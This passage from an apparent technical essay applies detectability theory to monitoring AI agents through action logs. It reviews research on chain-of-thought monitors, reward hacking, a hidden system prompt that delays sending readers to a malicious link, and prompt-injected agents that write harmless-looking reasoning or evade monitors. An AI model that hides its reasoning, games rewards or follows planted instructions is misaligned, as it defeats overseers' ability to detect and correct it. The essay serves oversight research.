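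The complexity of the intersection problem was unknown for automata whose only cycles are self-loops, so Masopust started from the universality problem instead. That problem is to decide whether an automaton accepts every possible string.

### Methods since 2021

Much of the recent progress has been in extending the tests to systems that halt or go silent. The older observer and detector methods can give wrong answers for such systems, which limits their use for agents because most agent runs end.

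Zhang's unified method applies the pair test without either standard assumption. For finite runs, the test is the one above. For infinite runs, a system fails only if it can also continue forever after the copies separate. The earlier agent whose last entry is "finished" fails the finite-run test but passes the infinite-run one, because its copies separate only when they finish.

In his other 2021 paper, Zhang does the same for strong periodic detectability and gives two algorithms that stay within NL. A system fails if its log can go around a cycle of uncertain estimates, or if it can reach an uncertain estimate from which some possible run continues forever without another entry. An agent fails in the second way if it endlessly rewrites an unlogged memory file while its state is uncertain.

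Zhao and colleagues aim for convenience rather than speed. Existing model-checking programs such as MCHyper and HyperQube can check any property a designer has written in HyperLTL, without a special algorithm for each one. However, their formula for strong detectability is weaker than the standard definition. It requires any two runs with the same log to agree eventually, but sets no single deadline for all runs, so the agent with one web page would pass. A designer who needs the standard definition should use the pair test.

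*Verification of K- and Infinite-Step Strong/Weak Anonymity Using Concurrent Compositions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to check whether a system keeps an intruder from ever determining its state, now or in the recent past. It composes an automaton with an observer, rather than with a second copy of itself, so the check still takes exponential time. Zhang's unified method likewise needs only pairs of states to check whether someone watching the system can infer something, but needs an observer and exponential time to check whether the system conceals something.

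Weak detectability is still computationally hard to check, and the PSPACE result gives little reason to expect that to change. I don't think this is a serious loss for an overseer, because passing the weak test is almost no reason to trust a schema.

### Checking a schema in advance and tracking a live run

All this computation is done at design time, to check what a schema guarantees across every possible log. During a run there is only one log, so the overseer's program stores only the current estimate and does not have to build the rest of the observer.

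For a 30-state model, the program can work out in advance which states can follow each state on each kind of log entry, including any unobservable events. Each update then takes at most 900 yes-or-no checks, one for each pair of old and new states. A log with a million entries therefore takes at most 900 million checks, which a laptop can handle easily. The countdown agent is no harder to track than any other 30-state agent, even though it has 537 million possible estimates.

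Tracking identifies the agent's current state whenever the estimate contains only one state, even if the system is neither strongly nor weakly detectable. When the estimate contains several states, the overseer can't tell from tracking alone whether more log entries will narrow them to one. A design-time check can determine this, and the check for strong detectability also gives an upper limit on how long it will take. The designer has to repeat the check whenever the log schema or the agent's possible behavior changes, because a new tool or a dropped field can produce two runs that look the same in the log.

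The computation needed for both checks depends on the number of states, which small additions to a model can increase quickly. The agent that restarts at least once every fifty entries needs a counter, which turns its two states into about 100 and its four pairs into about 10,000. Every independent yes-or-no fact in the model, such as whether the agent has read a certain file, doubles the number of states and quadruples the number of pairs. With twenty such facts, there are about a million states and a trillion pairs, and even the faster check becomes slow. Combining several agents in one model also multiplies their numbers of states.

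## What to count as the state of an AI agent

A designer has to decide what the agent's states are before counting the states and pairs in these checks. This choice is usually obvious for a factory machine but not for an AI agent, and the same log can be sufficient under one choice and useless under another.

The table shows the four main candidates for an agent's state, and what each would be for the office agent just after it has read a document from the folder.

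| Candidate state | What it is at this moment |
|---|---|
| Token context | All the text the model will read before its next output: the system prompt, the user's request, earlier tool calls and their results, the model's own reasoning, and the document |
| Activations | The numbers inside the model as it processes that text |
| Workflow stage and stored memory | What the harness keeps: the stage "gathering", saved notes, permission to send email |
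| Aim | Whether the agent is revising contracts for the user or collecting files for a stranger |

The three-state office model mixes two of these. Gathering and Drafting are workflow stages, while Diverted is an aim.

### The token context

A language model reads the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its context window, adds one more to the end and repeats. Once the window is full, each new token pushes out the oldest one. In *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024) treated this sliding window as the state of a dynamical system and asked whether someone who sees only the output can recover it. They ran their experiments on GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, which are now very old, but their main argument applies to any model with such a window.

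Suppose the window holds c tokens, written x₁(t), …, x_c(t) at step t. The model φ turns the window into a vector, and a rule π turns that vector into the next token. Both are deterministic. At each step,

xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ₊₁(t) for i < c, and x_c(t+1) = π(φ(x(t))).

An overseer who starts watching at step 0, without knowing what is in the window, can reason as follows:

1. After one step, the last place in the window holds the token that the model has just produced, which the overseer saw.
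2. After another step, that token has moved one place to the left and a new visible token has taken the last place. After t steps, the overseer knows the last t places.
3. The window has only c places. After c steps, all the unknown text has dropped out, and the overseer knows the whole window.

From then on, the overseer can reconstruct the full state. If the overseer also knows the starting text, they know the state at every step. Liu and colleagues don't discuss detectability, but their result implies that if every token is a log entry, the agent is strongly detectable with n no larger than c.

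The starting text can take a very long time to drop out of the context window, though. If the window holds a million tokens and the agent finishes after 200,000, the text never drops out. In practice, the overseer has to know that text.

The model in this argument also reads only its own output, whereas an agent's context window includes user messages and tool results. The argument still works if the log includes all of that text, but an action log usually doesn't. If the log records that the agent opened a file but omits the file's contents, a single entry may correspond to thousands of unknown tokens in the window. A clean document and one with a planted sentence would then produce the same log entry but different states.

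If an agent's state is its token context, an action log would fail this test even for an agent that nobody could divert. Suppose the model's reasoning begins with "OK" on one run and "Okay" on another, but every tool call is the same. The contexts differ, so the log doesn't determine the state. No overseer would care about that difference, so the token context is a poor choice of state for judging action logs.

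### What a hidden prompt does

Many providers put a system prompt, hidden from the user, in front of the conversation. The harness keeps it in the window throughout, so the last step of the argument fails. Liu and colleagues model this by adding a place at the front of the window whose contents only the provider knows.

They tested how much this matters by trying 100 different one-token system prompts with ordinary sentences as user prompts. The model always chose its highest-scoring token. The largest group of system prompts that led to identical output contained about 35% of the system prompts for GPT-2 and about 20% for LLaMA-2-7B. An observer could not tell the prompts within a group apart, even after 100 tokens of output.

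An observer who chooses the user prompt can do much better. Liu and colleagues optimized a user prompt so that GPT-2 would produce different outputs under different hidden prompts. This cut the largest group of hidden prompts sharing an output to about 1% of the 1,000 they tried, which still leaves about ten possibilities. Choosing an input to tell hidden prompts apart resembles the homing experiments described earlier.

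They also built a hidden prompt for LLaMA-2-7B that changed the output only after a delay. The user asked whether large language models are dangerous. The model opened with the same definition of a language model, word for word, whether the hidden prompt was harmless or malicious. It then continued normally under the harmless prompt but sent the reader to a link under the malicious one. The malicious prompt took less than ten minutes to make on old consumer graphics cards.

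Recording the system prompt, as the TRACE set-up mentioned earlier does, removes this particular ambiguity, but an outside overseer may not have access to that record.

### Sampling, summarized reasoning and outside memory

The original argument assumes that the model picks tokens deterministically, but agents often sample, picking the next token at random in proportion to the model's scores. The argument still holds when every token is visible, because the overseer can see which token entered the window and doesn't need to know why the model picked it.

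Sampling makes it harder to fill gaps in a log. If the model's choices were deterministic, someone who had the model, the starting text and every tool result could regenerate any missing reasoning by running the model again. With sampling, a second run may differ unless the harness saved the random seed and everything else runs exactly as before.

If the prompt is hidden, sampling makes strict detectability impossible. Liu and colleagues leave that case to future work, but their sampling rule gives every token a nonzero probability under any prompt, so no log, however long, can strictly rule out a prompt. (A harness that cuts off unlikely tokens would change this.) An overseer can still collect evidence about the prompt, because a token may be common after one prompt and rare after another. This calls for the probabilistic form of detectability rather than the strong or weak one.

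Some providers show only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it. The hidden tokens are in the context while the model works, so the overseer can't know the full state. Many different pieces of reasoning can have the same summary, so a summary helps only if it preserves the differences the overseer needs to see. Some harnesses remove old reasoning from the context after each turn. The overseer may then know the exact current context again, but still not know why the agent took its last action.

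Memory outside the context causes a similar problem, because a note saved last week can enter the context window today. Liu and colleagues tested a simple version, in which a hidden slot stored a trace of the model's previous output. The observer knew what the slot contained at the start, but not which of 20 settings controlled its updates. The largest group of trajectories with identical output contained about 80% of the possible trajectories for GPT-2 and about 30% for LLaMA-2-7B.

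### Activations and exact replay

Activations seem closer to what people mean by an agent's state of mind, and Liu and colleagues reserve the phrase "mental state" for them. But in an ordinary language model, the weights and the tokens in the context determine the activations, so anyone with both can recover the activations by running the model. In principle, then, if the weights are known, a log that determines the token context also determines the activations.

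In practice the overseer may not have the weights. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, a paper on checking autonomous systems while they run, Ferrando (2025) describes a language model's full reasoning state as inaccessible, with only its outputs and a few signals such as probabilities observable. That is true for most outsiders, but a developer with the weights and a complete transcript can learn much more about the model's state.

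Even a developer may not get an exact replay. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. A server that groups requests differently may therefore compute slightly different activations from the same tokens. If two possible next tokens have nearly equal scores, the rounding can change which one the model picks, and the replay then diverges from the original run. The developer can prevent this by feeding in the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones, but small numerical differences remain. The developer therefore has to decide how close two sets of activations must be to count as the same state.

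Some newer models do more internal computation for each visible token. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studies models that pass each token through the same layers several times. One of them, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, has 48 layers and runs them four times by default, for an effective depth of 192. For a fixed number of loops, the tokens and weights still determine the activations, so replay still works.

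Replay from tokens fails if the model feeds a vector back into itself instead of a token, because the transcript then omits part of the input to the next step. Liu and colleagues proved that some models of this kind are neither observable nor reconstructible, even though every step is deterministic. They did not prove this for all models with this kind of feedback.

### Why no test can run on the raw state

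A model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a context window of c tokens has V^c possible full contexts. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 and a window of 1,024, which gives about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ contexts. With a vocabulary of 200,000 and a window of a million tokens, the number has about 5.3 million digits.

The pair test would have to search up to V^(2c) pairs, and the observer could have up to 2^(V^c) − 1 estimates. Tracking a live run is no easier if it requires storing a yes-or-no value for every context.

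Liu and colleagues could answer their question without listing any contexts, because they only had to track tokens as they moved through the window. There is no similar shortcut for a log of tool calls, because whether two contexts can lead to the same call depends on the model's weights and can't be determined from how the window slides.

Someone therefore has to group contexts into a manageable number of states, by hand or with a program that learns an automaton from traces. Grouping loses information. Suppose two contexts both count as "on task", but one contains a planted instruction the agent hasn't acted on yet. The same next tool call may lead to a different state from each context. A model that merges them into one state has to allow both outcomes, which makes the overseer's estimate larger.

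### Workflow stage and stored memory

The harness is ordinary software, and much of what it stores already takes discrete values. For example, a permission is valid or expired, and a task is open or closed. The harness is therefore the easiest of the four candidates to fit into the theory of discrete event systems.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that keep state between tasks. It counts memories, task lists, permissions, credentials, commitments and the conditions that trigger an action as state. An overseer would want to know these things because, in the survey's examples, a stored credential may still grant access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a false memory planted in one session can take effect in a much later one. A log of only the later session would leave the agent's starting state unknown.

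For instance, suppose the office agent's harness has three stages: gathering, drafting and awaiting approval. Its permission to send email is either valid or expired, and its memory file either has or hasn't changed since a person last reviewed it. That gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 states and 144 pairs of states. If the overseer knows the initial state and the harness logs every change, the agent is strongly detectable with no delay, like the two-state agent with the improved log.

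Suppose the permission can expire without a log entry. After the harness grants permission, the estimate includes both a valid permission and an expired one. A successful email shows that the permission was valid when the agent sent it, but it could have expired since. If the agent keeps working, this uncertainty can last indefinitely, so strong detectability fails. Adding an entry for expiration to the log schema fixes this.

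Not every harness will provide those entries. Ding and colleagues coded 435 works and found more attention to storing and retrieving state than to governing it, restoring it or giving it up. In a small pilot, they also identified governance information that current memory software doesn't expose.

Even a complete record of the harness may not reveal what the agent is trying to do. It may show that the agent is drafting, that it has permission to send email and that its memory file changed at 10:15, but an agent revising contracts for the user and an agent preparing to leak them could both match that record.

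### The agent's aim

The agent's aim is usually what the overseer most wants to know, and it is the hardest of the four to define. No variable in the harness contains it. One option is to define it by behavior, for example by calling the agent diverted if it would send the folder to a stranger given the chance. An agent can revise the contracts properly while collecting files for someone else, so a model with only "on task" and "diverted" may need a third state for doing both.

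Under the behavioral definition, the weights and the full context determine the aim, because they determine how likely the model is to take each action in each situation. A complete transcript therefore contains enough information, in principle, to determine the aim, but nobody has a reliable way to infer the aim from it.

*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons that a monitor reading a model's reasoning can fail. The relevant information may be missing, or it may be there but the monitor can't interpret it. Detectability covers only missing information. It assumes that the overseer has a correct model of the agent and can recognize every log entry that distinguishes one state from another.

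### Monitors that read actions and monitors that read reasoning

Experiments with monitors give some idea of how much an action log reveals about an agent's aim. The monitor, usually another language model, reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its written reasoning (chain of thought), or both. The monitor's judgment may be wrong, so these experiments don't test detectability itself.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations in 24 environments, of three types:

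- Some change one thing about the task, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can identify why the model's behavior changed.
- Some use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used.
- Others test whether the monitor can predict a measurable property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Giving monitors more time to think also helped more when they could read the agent's reasoning.

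OpenAI also tried asking the model follow-up questions after it had finished, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy". Monitors improved more when they could read the reasoning behind the model's reply than when they saw only the reply. Unlike a restart, a follow-up question keeps the agent's context intact, so it could help an overseer who still has access to the agent. OpenAI calls these results preliminary.

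*Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) covers longer agent runs, on 331 command-line tasks in which an agent can pass the automatic check without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 produced 3,632 runs with a hack and 2,352 legitimate ones. A language-model judge then scored the runs. Its AUC, the probability that it gives a random hacked run a higher score than a random legitimate one, was 0.97 for full transcripts and 0.92 without the reasoning. Guessing gives 0.5.

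Part of that drop may have come from removing the prompt that told the agent to hack, which was also in the full transcripts. According to *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same data, removing that prompt but keeping the reasoning lowered the AUC to 0.95. The loss from removing the reasoning alone may therefore have been closer to 0.03 than to 0.05. Without reasoning, the AUC was 0.95 for GPT-5.4, 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

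These good scores show that the judge ranks runs well, but most of its flags could still be wrong if hacks are rare. With the hacking prompt removed and the reasoning kept, the judge caught 62% of hacks while wrongly flagging 5% of legitimate runs. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 runs contained a hack, the judge would catch about six of them and also flag about 50 legitimate runs, so roughly one flag in nine would be correct.

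A smaller detector depended much more on the reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained an encoder, a small model that turns a transcript into a score, only on transcripts that included reasoning. Its AUC was just 0.62 on transcripts without reasoning, but this reflects what the encoder had learned to use and is weak evidence of how much information the actions contained.

The experiments suggest that detailed action logs contain a lot of evidence about misbehavior that has already happened. A reward hack is a series of actions, and the log in *Terminal Wrench* included the commands that carried it out. Detecting one is closer to finding out what happened than to inferring the agent's present aim. A diverted office agent that has only read documents and edited drafts has left no such evidence. OpenAI's tests of why a model changed its behavior come closer to testing whether a monitor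 can infer aim, and monitors that read only actions did much worse on them.

Action logs may also become harder to interpret. *CoT Monitoring*, an earlier paper by OpenAI researchers, describes agents finding more complex and less detectable hacks as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continued.

### Can the overseer trust the written reasoning?

One response is to add the agent's reasoning to the log. The main objection is that written reasoning may not reflect what drives the agent's behavior. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) acknowledges that nothing guarantees a match but cites evidence that the two are often correlated.

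Guan and colleagues reply that a monitor doesn't need a full account of the model's computation. A model doing long multiplication may leave out 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the rest. This argument works for steps the monitor can fill in, but not when the omitted step is the decision to follow a planted instruction.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses the requirement with the quantity I(Z;O|X), where X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning and O is the model's final answer or action. It measures how much the reasoning reveals about the action to someone who already knows the prompt. If it is zero, reading the reasoning can't improve a prediction of the action.

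Training can make a model's reasoning less informative about what the model is doing. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained with rewards that didn't match the stated task. These models hacked the reward at least 59% of the time on coding tasks and at least 93% on two other kinds of task, compared with an average of 5% for control models. Their reasoning either appeared to comply with the task or shrank to short, uninformative phrases. A stronger monitor helped only when the reasoning still contained evidence that predicted the hack, such as a draft of the code.

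*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that, when trained under strong pressure to satisfy a monitor, kept exploiting the test while writing reasoning that looked harmless. It recommends keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward.

Wang and colleagues measured what happens when a model does more computation out of sight. They gave small Ouro models the correct answer as a "user's guess" and checked whether the written reasoning admitted relying on it. Their score adjusts for questions that the model would have answered correctly anyway:

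score = min(F / R, 1), with R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁.

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of answers that are correct with and without the guess. F is the share of correct answers given with the guess that the monitor flags as relying on it. If the guess raises the share of correct answers from 20% to 80%, R is 0.75. A monitor that flags 60% of the correct answers given with the guess scores 0.6 / 0.75 = 0.8.

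When Wang and colleagues told the 1.4-billion-parameter model to conceal its use of the guess and raised the number of loops from four to eight, its score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions. But scores stayed fairly stable on five of the eight tasks, and looped models were no less monitorable overall than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

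Evidence on the monitorability of the largest models has become less encouraging over the past year. In December 2025, OpenAI found that two of its large reinforcement learning runs had not meaningfully reduced monitorability. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI added that Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them. OpenAI also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety and security restrictions.

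Individual declines in monitorability can be misleading. Guan and colleagues attributed an apparent drop on an earlier test of deliberate underperformance to random noise. The model mostly wasn't underperforming on purpose, so the monitor had little to find. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. It found that better base models can do more without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can increase models' control over what they write. The UK AI Security Institute sees a similar trend. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) described in *Loss of Oversight* how oversight was likely to erode. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties oversight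 depends on were weakening, some faster than expected.

A designer who adds reasoning to the log should therefore assume that a diverted agent can write harmless-looking reasoning. In the two-state model, such reasoning is possible in both states, so it never removes "diverted" from the estimate. A passage in which the agent plans to send the folder to a stranger could reduce the estimate to {1}, if the overseer can tell that the agent is planning this and not quoting the planted instruction to reject it. Logging the reasoning may expose some diverted agents before they act. But if a diverted agent can keep writing harmless-looking reasoning while it reads and edits, the log still isn't strongly detectable with respect to the agent's aim.

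## Where the model of the agent comes from

Strong and weak detectability are properties of a model, which is a table of states, events and log entries. The tables for the office agent are invented. For a real agent, a designer can build the table from two main sources: the harness's code, which limits what the agent can do, and traces, or logs of past runs, which contain only what the agent has done. A model built from code tends to allow too much, while one built from traces tends to leave something out, and these two errors have opposite effects on the test.

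### Reading the model from the harness

Many frameworks for building agents make the developer lay out the agent's workflow as a graph. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts this graph from four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK). Each node is a step, such as a call to the language model, a tool call or a human approval, and each edge is a permitted move to another step. LangGraph developers declare the edges themselves. The program infers them from a list of tasks in CrewAI and from the order in which agents speak in AutoGen.

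One of their examples is an email agent that classifies a message, passes it to an urgent or a normal handler, drafts a reply and sends it. Suppose each handler has its own drafting node and the log records only tool names. A "draft" entry could then have come from either node, so the overseer can't tell whether the agent treated the message as urgent. Because the states come from the code and the entries come from the log, a detectability test could pass or fail.

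The program treats every branch as possible, so the extracted graph may include paths the agent never takes. Xavier and colleagues note that the paths through the graph are a superset of the real runs. The graph is therefore an over-approximating model, which allows every run the agent can make and possibly more.

That holds only if the program reads the graph correctly and the graph stays fixed. In 27 tests on small stand-in workflows, the program found every node and edge, but nobody has measured its accuracy on the variety of code that developers write. Some frameworks also let the workflow change during a run, for example by adding another agent to a team. Other agents have no fixed workflow and plan as they go. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that an agent's plan depends partly on chance and may be open-ended. If an agent can call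 any tool at any time, its graph is little more than a list of tools.

The graph also contains nothing about the agent's aim. A designer can add it by giving each step an on-task and a diverted version, with an unobservable "divert" event wherever the agent reads outside text. But the first office table was based on the assumption that a diverted agent never edits, which nothing in a harness enforces. In a model based only on the code, a diverted agent must therefore be able to do everything an on-task agent can do, so once diversion is possible, no log entry can rule it out. The code can still guarantee that certain steps involve no outside text, or that a restart clears the context.

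Assumptions about the language model can make the table smaller but less complete. *Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a way to check workflows in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It assumes that if a language-model step starts with its preconditions met, the step can produce a result that meets its postconditions. This assumption is reasonable for checking whether a workflow makes sense. But a detectability model that includes only the successful results omits every run in which the language model produces something else, so it no longer over-approximates the agent.

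### Learning an automaton from traces

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho and colleagues build a finite automaton without looking at the harness's code. Their method has four steps:

1. Turn each message in a trace into an activity, usually the name of the tool that the agent called. A message with no tool call gets another label, such as who wrote it and what type of content it has.
2. Put all the traces into a prefix tree. Traces follow the same path while their activities match and branch where they differ, so every distinct beginning of a trace has its own state.
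3. Merge all the states that have the same last activity.
4. Delete any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state.

For example, suppose the office agent has two traces, "read, edit, send" and "read, read, edit, send". The prefix tree has seven states, including the start. Merging reduces them to four: Start, Read, Edit and Send. The second trace's extra "read" becomes a loop from Read back to itself. This loop occurs only once, and Read has another way out, so the last step deletes it. The finished automaton can't reproduce the second trace, even though the agent made that run.

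Cho and colleagues applied the method to larger collections, twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse the web, operate computers and phones, or serve customers. The automata had 7 to 43 states, one for each activity plus a start state. Their replay fitness, the average share of a trace's entries that the automaton can follow, was at least 0.997 on traces not used to build them. On the datasets where Cho and colleagues tested rejection, the automata rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled real traces.

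The automata also helped predict whether a run would fail. Across nine datasets, the AUROC (the AUC described earlier) ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with the highest score on customer-service tasks for a telecom company, the dataset with the 43-state automaton. Replay fitness alone predicted failure no better than guessing. The predictions also used information about each state, including message lengths and error rates, so the automaton's structure accounts for only part of their accuracy.

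### A test that every log passes

Every one of these automata passes a detectability test whatever the agent was doing, which makes them a poor choice for the test even though they are small and fit the traces closely.

This is because the merging step makes each state stand for the last activity in the log, so every transition labeled "send" leads to Send. After a single entry, the estimate contains only the state named after that entry. The automaton is therefore strongly detectable with n = 0. If the overseer also knows that the run began in Start, the state is never uncertain.

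This result is circular, because the method guarantees it for any set of traces, even randomly generated ones. After "read, edit, send", the overseer can conclude that the office agent is in Send, but this only repeats the last line of the log. An on-task agent and a diverted agent with the same log are in the same model state, so passing the test is no evidence that the overseer could tell them apart.

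Two findings in *Automata from Agent Traces* fit this diagnosis. On all twelve datasets, the automaton's state predicted the next activity about as well as the previous activity alone did, to within 0.0009 bits. For the customer-service agents, successful and failed runs produced automata with the same structure, differing only in how often the agents used each transition. An overseer of those agents would know the automaton's state after every log entry but not whether the task was going wrong.

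A more sophisticated merging rule doesn't solve the problem by itself. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) merges beginnings of runs whose rates of eventual or imminent failure are similar and stay similar after the same next events. Its automata averaged between 5.0 and 32.3 states, depending on the benchmark and on how far ahead they predicted. Each state has a failure risk, which an overseer would care about, but a program computes the state from the log, so the state is never in doubt. If the current state has a 60% failure risk, the overseer knows the state exactly but doesn't know whether this run will fail.

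Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) come closer to recovering hidden states in *ATLAS*. They ran an agent 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable computers, which it tried to break into. A language model sorted every command and its output into categories. An older algorithm, Alergia, then built a prefix tree and merged states only if what followed them looked statistically similar. The results are Markov chains, which give the probability of each next state. Two of them had 41 and 57 states.

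In such a chain, two states can have the same last entry but different futures. An overseer who joins midway may be unable to tell them apart, so detectability is an open question. But the circularity applies again for an overseer who reads from the beginning, because Alergia's models are deterministic and the log determines the path through them.

Alergia can also separate states only when their recorded histories differ. Two runs may have matching logs so far even though a planted instruction has diverted one of them. Both runs then stay in the same state, and the diversion appears only in the probabilities of what comes next. In one example, the agent discovers that it can run any command as administrator. It takes over the machine immediately in 30% of cases and explores further in the rest. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues write that they don't know exactly why it makes one of these needless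 checks. The cause might be a hidden state or chance, and the chain would look the same in either case.

To avoid the circularity, a designer needs information about the state that doesn't come from the log under test. The designer could, for example, stage runs with planted instructions, keep the full context, and label each moment "on task" or "diverted" by a fixed rule. The labels become the states of the model, and the projection hides them from the overseer. This model could fail a detectability test, so passing would be evidence that the state can be inferred from the log. The strength of that evidence would still depend on how well the labels capture the agent's aim.

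### Letting experts choose the states

In *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), experts in the agent's field choose the states. For a household robot, they list yes-or-no facts such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. Past traces then supply the probabilities of moving from one state to another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next in 31 of those cases, which gives a probability of about 17%.

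During a run, the monitor calculates the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes if that chance falls below a threshold. In household tests, prompting the agent again at that point cut unsafe behavior by about 65%, while task completion fell to about 80% of its original level.

These states are meaningful, but the monitor doesn't have to infer them because it receives the robot's actual situation at every step. An office agent has no sensor that reports whether it is diverted. When Cho and colleagues rebuilt the method for ordinary agent traces, they had no expert-chosen facts, so they used the last activity as the state. The rebuilt version predicted failures with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.72 on five datasets, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their own method.

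*ProbGuard* handles behavior missing from the traces by giving a small probability to every transition that the experts consider possible. Strong detectability depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are. A model built this way can therefore over-approximate the agent, provided the experts haven't ruled out something the agent can do. Deleting rare transitions can make the model omit behavior that the agent is capable of.

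### Finer states need more data

Designers who want more informative states usually add detail, which spreads the same traces over more states. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) measured this on a company's purchasing log of 251,734 cases and about 1.6 million events, produced by people and ordinary software rather than AI agents. For each of three definitions of a state, the paper counted how many distinct combinations of state and next action the log contained, and how many decisions fell into combinations with few examples.

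| What defines a state | States | Combinations of state and next action | Decisions in combinations with under 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current activity | 42 | 498 | 3.2% |
| Also the item type and whether invoices need a goods receipt | 190 | 1,217 | 6.8% |
| Also the value, and whether a person or a system acted | 668 | 3,262 | 12.5% |

With the finest definition of a state, one decision in eight had fewer than 1,000 precedents in a log of 1.6 million events. Pal and Bhattacharya expect that adding an agent's memory, retrieved documents or dialogue history would usually make this shortage of precedents worse. The details they added to the state definition also came from fields in the log, so even the 668 states contain no information that the log doesn't record.

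Agent developers often have far less data. The break-in agent ran 20 times on a machine, with at most 20 turns per run. That gives at most 400 steps, or about seven for each state in the 57-state chain. Computing power is much less of a constraint, since even 668 states give only about 446,000 pairs for the pair test.

### What traces cannot rule out

More data helps, but the main difficulty remains that traces are all positive examples. They record what the agent did and never what it can't do. Any collection of traces fits both an automaton that allows only those traces and one that allows everything. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that no method can reliably identify the automaton behind a set of traces from positive examples alone. They claim only to recover which activities followed which in the traces.

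For that smaller goal, they prove a guarantee. Suppose the traces are independent, there are r transitions to find, and each one appears in a trace with probability at least p. Then the traces will include every transition with probability at least 1 − δ if their number N satisfies

N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

For a coding agent with 51 transitions, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 693 traces are enough. If one transition appears in only one run in a million, the same formula requires about 6.9 million traces. The designer can't estimate p for a transition that hasn't appeared yet. An attacker can also break the independence assumption by waiting until the designer has finished collecting traces.

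A model can have high replay fitness and still lack rare behavior, because rare behavior barely affects an average. For the same coding agent, fitness reached 0.99 after 240 of the 1,600 training traces, but new states kept appearing until about 1,200. A transition that occurs once in every thousand runs has a 20% chance of never appearing in 1,600 traces and a 32% chance of appearing exactly once, in which case the filter would normally delete it. So the finished automaton would probably not include it.

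### How errors in the model affect the test

The two results below are derived here from the definitions, not taken from the literature. Both compare a real agent with a model that has the same states and log entries. The model over-approximates the agent, meaning it allows every run of the real agent and possibly others.

**If the model is strongly detectable, so is the real agent.** The proof has three steps:

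1. Take any log the agent can produce, and any state in the agent's estimate for that log. Some real run leaves that log and ends in that state. The model allows the same run, so the state is in the model's estimate too. The agent's estimate is therefore never larger than the model's.
2. Strong detectability of the model gives a number n such that the model's estimate is a single state once the log has more than n entries. This applies to every real run, because the model allows them all.
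3. The agent's estimate always contains at least the state the agent is actually in. It lies inside the model's estimate, which has only one state, so it contains exactly that state. The same n works for the agent.

The argument also works for strong periodic detectability and for the versions that cover finite runs. But it requires the model and the agent to have the same states, so an automaton with states such as Read and Send can't support a conclusion about whether the agent is diverted.

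The agent may pass the test even if the model fails, because the failure may depend on runs that the agent never makes. The pair test identifies two runs that cause the failure, so a designer can check whether the agent could make both.

Suppose a model allows only real runs but may omit some. If this model fails, the real agent fails too. The agent over-approximates the model, so if the agent were strongly detectable, then by the first result the model would pass.

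**Weak detectability does not carry over in either direction.** Two small examples prove this. In both, the agent starts in state 0 (on task) and may move to state 1 (diverted).

- The model passes but the agent fails. The real agent only reads, and any read may divert it, so the estimate is {0,1} after the first entry and stays there. The model also allows the agent to edit in state 0 without being diverted. Endless editing keeps the model's estimate at {0}, but the real agent never makes that run.
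- The agent passes but the model fails. The real agent only edits, and editing never diverts it, so its estimate is always {0}. A cautious designer allows for the possibility that an edit diverts the agent, after which it keeps editing. The model's estimate is then {0,1} after every entry.

Swapping the model and the agent in these examples proves the same for a model that omits real runs.

For strong detectability, the conclusions depend on which kind of error the model contains:

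| The model, with the same states as the agent | If the model passes | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Allows every real run, and possibly others | The agent is strongly detectable | No conclusion |
| Allows only real runs, but may omit some | No conclusion | The agent is not strongly detectable |
| Omits some real runs and adds others | No conclusion | No conclusion |

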